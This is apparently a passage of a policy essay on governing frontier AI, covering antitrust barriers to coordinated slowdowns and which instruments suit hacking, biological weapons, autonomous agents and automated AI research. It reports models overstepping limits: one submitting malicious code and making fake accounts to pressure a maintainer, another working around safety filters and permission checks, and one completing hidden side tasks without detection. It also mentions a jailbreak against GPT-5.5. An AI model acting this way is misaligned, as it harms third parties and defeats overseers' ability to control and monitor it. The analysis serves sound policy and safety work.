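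The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. They will have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, since talking about safety or praising a rival's essay isn't an agreement. They will also have to show what they lost, which means estimating how good their chatbots would otherwise have been. As of October 3, no court had allowed them to represent other subscribers (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

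Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether less competition would be safer. Felstead (2026) warned in June, before anyone had sued, that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

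Such agreements have drawn suspicion before. American carmakers presented a joint programme on pollution controls as cooperation for cleaner air. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using it to delay the controls, and the companies settled without admitting the charge.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it would challenge a plan, and several of the experts thought this would suit AI safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Sharing a method for testing models carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a release date.

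The companies have found little sympathy in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt them. The head of the Federal Trade Commission doubted their sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

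A law that required every developer to wait would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than agreeing with each other. But Trump has rejected calls for such regulation. Each company can still slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November, but it loses ground if the others don't follow. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the threat of triple damages gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep their companies from discussing the pace of development with competitors at all.

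### What the lasting cases have in common

No single condition explains every case of lasting restraint, but several recur.

| Condition | Where it helped | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Users lose little | Unleaded petrol, CFC substitutes | Yes for filtering out dangerous abilities, no for slowing all progress |
| Nobody can earn much by breaking the rule | Geoengineering | No |
| Violations are easy to see | Nuclear plants | Partly, for large data centres |
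| Officials get blamed for saying yes | Challenge trials | Rarely |
| Some powerful companies gain from the rule | Leaded petrol, CFCs | Partly, because the industry is divided |
| Limiting use also slows development | Nuclear power | Partly, because developers can use their own models |

Data centres are easy to see, but Korzekwa notes that one training an AI model may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. The case of CFCs suggests that good measurement can make up for this kind of problem. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that somebody was making a banned CFC again, traced much of it to eastern China, and saw emissions fall soon after they published. Air samples can't detect a training run, however, so inspectors would need access to the chips or the company's records.

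Divisions within the industry could help or defeat restraint. Anthropic says it wants a legal waiting period that would bind its rivals, much as DuPont wanted a treaty that would bind other chemical makers. But DuPont had a replacement product to sell, while an AI company that waits has to sell its old model for longer. The company could stop supporting the rule as soon as it fell behind its rivals.

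Memorable accidents also helped to sustain restraint. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Chernobyl and Fukushima, and Korzekwa suspects that such events shape opinion for decades, though not always sensibly. Most AI cases with named victims so far involve young people who died after long conversations with chatbots, and laws to protect children have advanced furthest. Even Trump's order against state AI laws proposed a federal law that would leave child-safety rules alone. Cyberattacks have produced no comparable public campaign, perhaps because few victims know whether AI was involved.

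## Which instrument fits which dangerous capability?

Verified access works best for restricting help with making biological weapons. It also works for restricting the ability to find software flaws, but only until open-weight models can do this equally well. Design rules and liability suit autonomous agents, because an agent's accident often leaves a record and a company that can be held responsible. Rules about sales have little effect on automated AI research, since its main users are the developers themselves. A tax high enough to change behaviour would mostly reduce harm from ordinary use, which is a much bigger concern for agents than for the other three capabilities.

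### Software flaws

On December 1, the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, published the latest official test of AI hacking, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than an earlier test network and no planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped find the PHP flaws, failed every time.

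In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model succeeded in all 12 runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a smaller jump on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any in the top "Elite" category.

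Anyone who runs software has a reason to want AI with cybersecurity skills. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes officials testing frontier models as a way to defend public services. Attackers want the same skills, so most of the harm comes from rare misuse. Anthropic has begun to separate the two uses. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says any Fable customer may search source code for flaws, but filters still block riskier security work.

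### Biological weapons

In the same document, dated September 1, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic doesn't think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but is somewhat unsure.

In a review of the public evidence, MCNAIR argues that that second judgement may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Tests of the newer Mythos 5.2 gave mixed results. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce what participants had done with its help, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Yet no participant's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the higher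 threshold, but doubts that tests like these would give advance warning of a model that crosses it.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capability, one step below the "Critical" rating it gives the model for hacking (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026)). SecureBio's outside assessment, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

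Medical researchers want AI that is capable in biology, and Anthropic says it is often hard to tell their work from an attacker's. The danger is again rare misuse, but each attacker could do far more damage. Checking users is probably easier here than in cybersecurity, where almost every organisation has software to defend. Few people need help with dangerous pathogens, and most of them work for institutions that can vouch for them.

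### Autonomous agents

An agent is a model that carries out a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Firms want agents so that they can delegate whole tasks. The nonprofit evaluator METR found that models' software-engineering capability had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it grows about sevenfold in a year.

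The typical danger is that an agent pursues an innocent task by harmful means. During a British government test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, the AI Security Institute reported in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The institute paused its riskiest tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the July incident as one of several across the sector. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

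Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety filters or permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. At that rate, a company whose agents produced a million responses a day could still see up to 100 cases each day.

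So far, the best-documented serious incidents have happened in testing, before release. As firms give agents more work, accidents in ordinary use will probably become more important.

### Automated AI research

The companies that build this capability are also its main customers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and found that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and the figure drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

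Anthropic has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research, which it meets if progress is at least twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. The company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That review agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement.

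Models could become much more capable inside a company before anyone knows how to control them. If they did, almost all of the resulting harm would begin before release.

### A comparison with assumed numbers

If a tax doubles the price of a flaw-finding model, ordinary use falls by 53% at the elasticity of −1.1 used earlier. Attackers probably care less about price. If their elasticity is −0.1, misuse falls by only 7%, and halving it would require a price about 1,000 times as high. Nobody has measured attackers' elasticity, but −0.1 is reasonable for an attack whose cost the tax would raise from $50 to $100.

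Now suppose verified access stops 90% of misuse until an open-weight model catches up, and nothing afterwards. If that takes *L* months, the average reduction over the first year is

0.9 × *L* / 12

which is 60% for a lag of eight months. To compare the effect on ordinary use, suppose that filters also prevent 5% of it during the lag. That is probably too high, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the customer then gets an answer from a weaker model.

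| What causes the harm | Lag | Reduction from doubling the price | Reduction from verified access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 8 months | 7% | 60% |
| Misuse | 3 months | 7% | 23% |
| Ordinary use | 8 months | 53% | 3% |
| Ordinary use | 3 months | 53% | 1% |

A shorter lag shrinks the advantage of verified access over the tax against misuse, but the tax does better only if the lag is less than a month. If the harm comes from ordinary use, the tax prevents much more of it. When a product causes both kinds of harm, the tax prevents more in total if ordinary use causes more than about half of the harm, or more than about a quarter with a three-month lag. But it does so by removing more than half of all ordinary use, including use that benefits people.

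Assuming that open-weight models lag closed ones by eight months is slightly optimistic for hacking. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. A lag of that length would make the average reduction 30 to 53%.

The 90% figure is less certain. The Decoder reports that testers at the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried on GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Verified access still beats the tax if it stops at least 10% of misuse with an eight-month lag, or 27% with a three-month lag.

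The calculation also leaves out what defenders do with the eight months. If they fixed enough flaws in that time to halve the harm in the remaining four months, the reduction over the year would be 77% instead of 60%. The tax, however, may reduce harm by less than 7%, because attackers could run a downloaded model without paying it.

### Harm before anyone buys

A token tax applies when someone buys tokens, an identity check when someone applies for access, and most product standards when a product goes on the market. A developer can therefore train a model and run thousands of copies internally for months without triggering any of them. Liability can still apply, but only after the harm. Hugging Face, for example, could have sued over the agents that broke into its systems.

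Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe when used inside the company than when used by customers. Strict sales rules could increase the risk if they led developers to keep their strongest models to themselves and use them to build stronger ones.

A limit on internal use would have to take effect before staff got the model. Anthropic already conducts a review at that point, but a law could require every developer to conduct one and let outsiders judge the result. For agents, the rule would also need to cover the test environment. Before resuming its tests, the AI Security Institute tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. These are reasonable minimum requirements for a company too.

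Monitoring may get harder, though. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported people were substantially less able to monitor the model by reading its written reasoning. Anthropic likewise found Mythos 5.1 unusually good at completing hidden side tasks without detection.

Slowing automated research would take more than keeping agents contained. In Cotra's simple model, researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally, so that

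pace of new methods ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If AI makes researchers four times as productive, they discover better methods twice as fast. To restore the old pace, a regulator would have to cut their experimental compute to a quarter, or to a ninth if AI made them nine times as productive. Limiting only the final training run would not restrict these experiments. An effective limit would have to cover how a company divides its compute between research and other work, which is far more intrusive than a cap on one large run.

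The regulator would also need a legal right to see the evidence. METR had unusual access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact what METR published and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 also falls on both sides of Anthropic's threshold of two, so a law with the same trigger would invite disputes. California already requires the largest developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this requirement doesn't limit that use.

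A limit would have to bind competitors too. In June, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It has since delayed one training run on its own, but only by weeks.

### Matching instruments to capabilities

The table adds limits on training and internal use to the four instruments, because they can act before a sale.

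| | Software flaws | Biological weapons | Autonomous agents | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on use | Weak: attackers would pay twice as much | Weak: one determined group matters more than total use | Moderate: fewer tasks mean fewer accidents | Weak: developers don't buy their own tokens |
| Verified access | Good for months: open-weight models then catch up | Good until open-weight models catch up: few people need the riskiest help | Weak: honest customers have accidents too | Weak: the staff are already authorised |
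| Design mandate | Moderate: refusals help until someone gets round them | Moderate: refusals help, but one failure could be disastrous | Good: inspectors can test stop controls and logs | Weak unless it covers unreleased models |
| Liability | Weak: victims rarely learn which model the attacker used | Weak: the damage could exceed what any company can pay | Good: logs can show whose agent did it | Weak: there may be no victim until it is too late |
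| Limits on training or internal use | Moderate: they delay attackers and defenders alike | Moderate: small specialised models could escape a compute threshold | Good for accidents in testing | Best: they apply where the research happens |

These are judgements about today's products, and the one on liability for agents depends on companies keeping logs that courts can obtain.

### Combining instruments

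A tax too small to deter attackers can still help against misuse if it pays for testing. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release and found that an early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused to help users evade biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the testing improved the model's own refusals, which are a useful backup if someone gets past the outer filters.

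A token tax works against verified access because defenders use more tokens than attackers. Suppose a hospital spends $5,000 searching all its systems for vulnerabilities, while an attacker spends $50 finding one way in. A tax that doubled the price of tokens would cost the hospital another $5,000 and the attacker another $50. A government that used both instruments would do well to exempt verified defenders from the tax.

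Compulsory insurance strengthens liability most for AI agents. Their accidents could be frequent and small enough for insurers to learn which precautions work. A design mandate that required logs would help both the insurer and the injured party. Insurers have no comparable record of accidents involving biological weapons, so compulsory insurance would probably amount to a ban there, as it would for other catastrophes.

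Liability can also discourage testing. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its model and releases the model anyway has created evidence that a future plaintiff could use, so its lawyers may prefer that it not test. Lawmakers can prevent this by making the tests compulsory. If they also gave companies that pass immunity from lawsuits, those companies would lose their reason to do more than the minimum.

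If developers were liable for every attacker they approved, they would reject more doubtful applicants, most of whom are honest. Liability only for careless checking would be safer, because it wouldn't punish a developer for being deceived by a good forgery.

Chip controls could make verified access more effective. If they lengthened the open-weight lag from four months to seven, the average reduction in misuse calculated above would rise from 30% to 53%. But a law against publishing dangerous weights would also take those models away from defenders who can't get verified access, such as small firms and researchers in countries the programmes exclude.

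### The case for strengthening defences instead

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should focus on making society resilient rather than try to stop capabilities from spreading. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and web browsers have access to more of the attack and can stop it whichever model wrote the message.

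Narayanan and Kapoor also think attempts to contain a capability make society brittle. The knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so containment will eventually fail, and people who relied on it won't have prepared. Meanwhile, containment concentrates power in a few companies. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to adapt.

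Software is their best case, because a patch can protect millions of computers within days and works against human attackers as well as AI. The *Record*'s September report on Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives them some support, since software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer without a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place.

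But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, says defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and he expects attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up. A hospital has to make sure an automatic repair won't shut down its equipment, while an attacker can try something and see what breaks. Fixing flaws already takes longer than finding them, and verified access gives maintainers more time to fix them.

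Defence is slower in biology. A new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to give to everyone, and no government can install better ventilation in every building before the next model comes out. Better ventilation and disease surveillance are still worth having whatever AI can do, because they also protect people against natural outbreaks. Until these defences are in place, restricting the most dangerous help from AI inconveniences relatively few people.

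The two sides disagree most about automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that rapid progress in a laboratory would quickly lead to power in the wider world, because organisations take years to change how they work. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration inside Anthropic over the next year, but its assessment can't show how quickly anyone else would adopt the results. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society can adapt to the resulting models as they spread. But slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't give anyone time to prepare for a model that could do serious damage from inside the company that built it.
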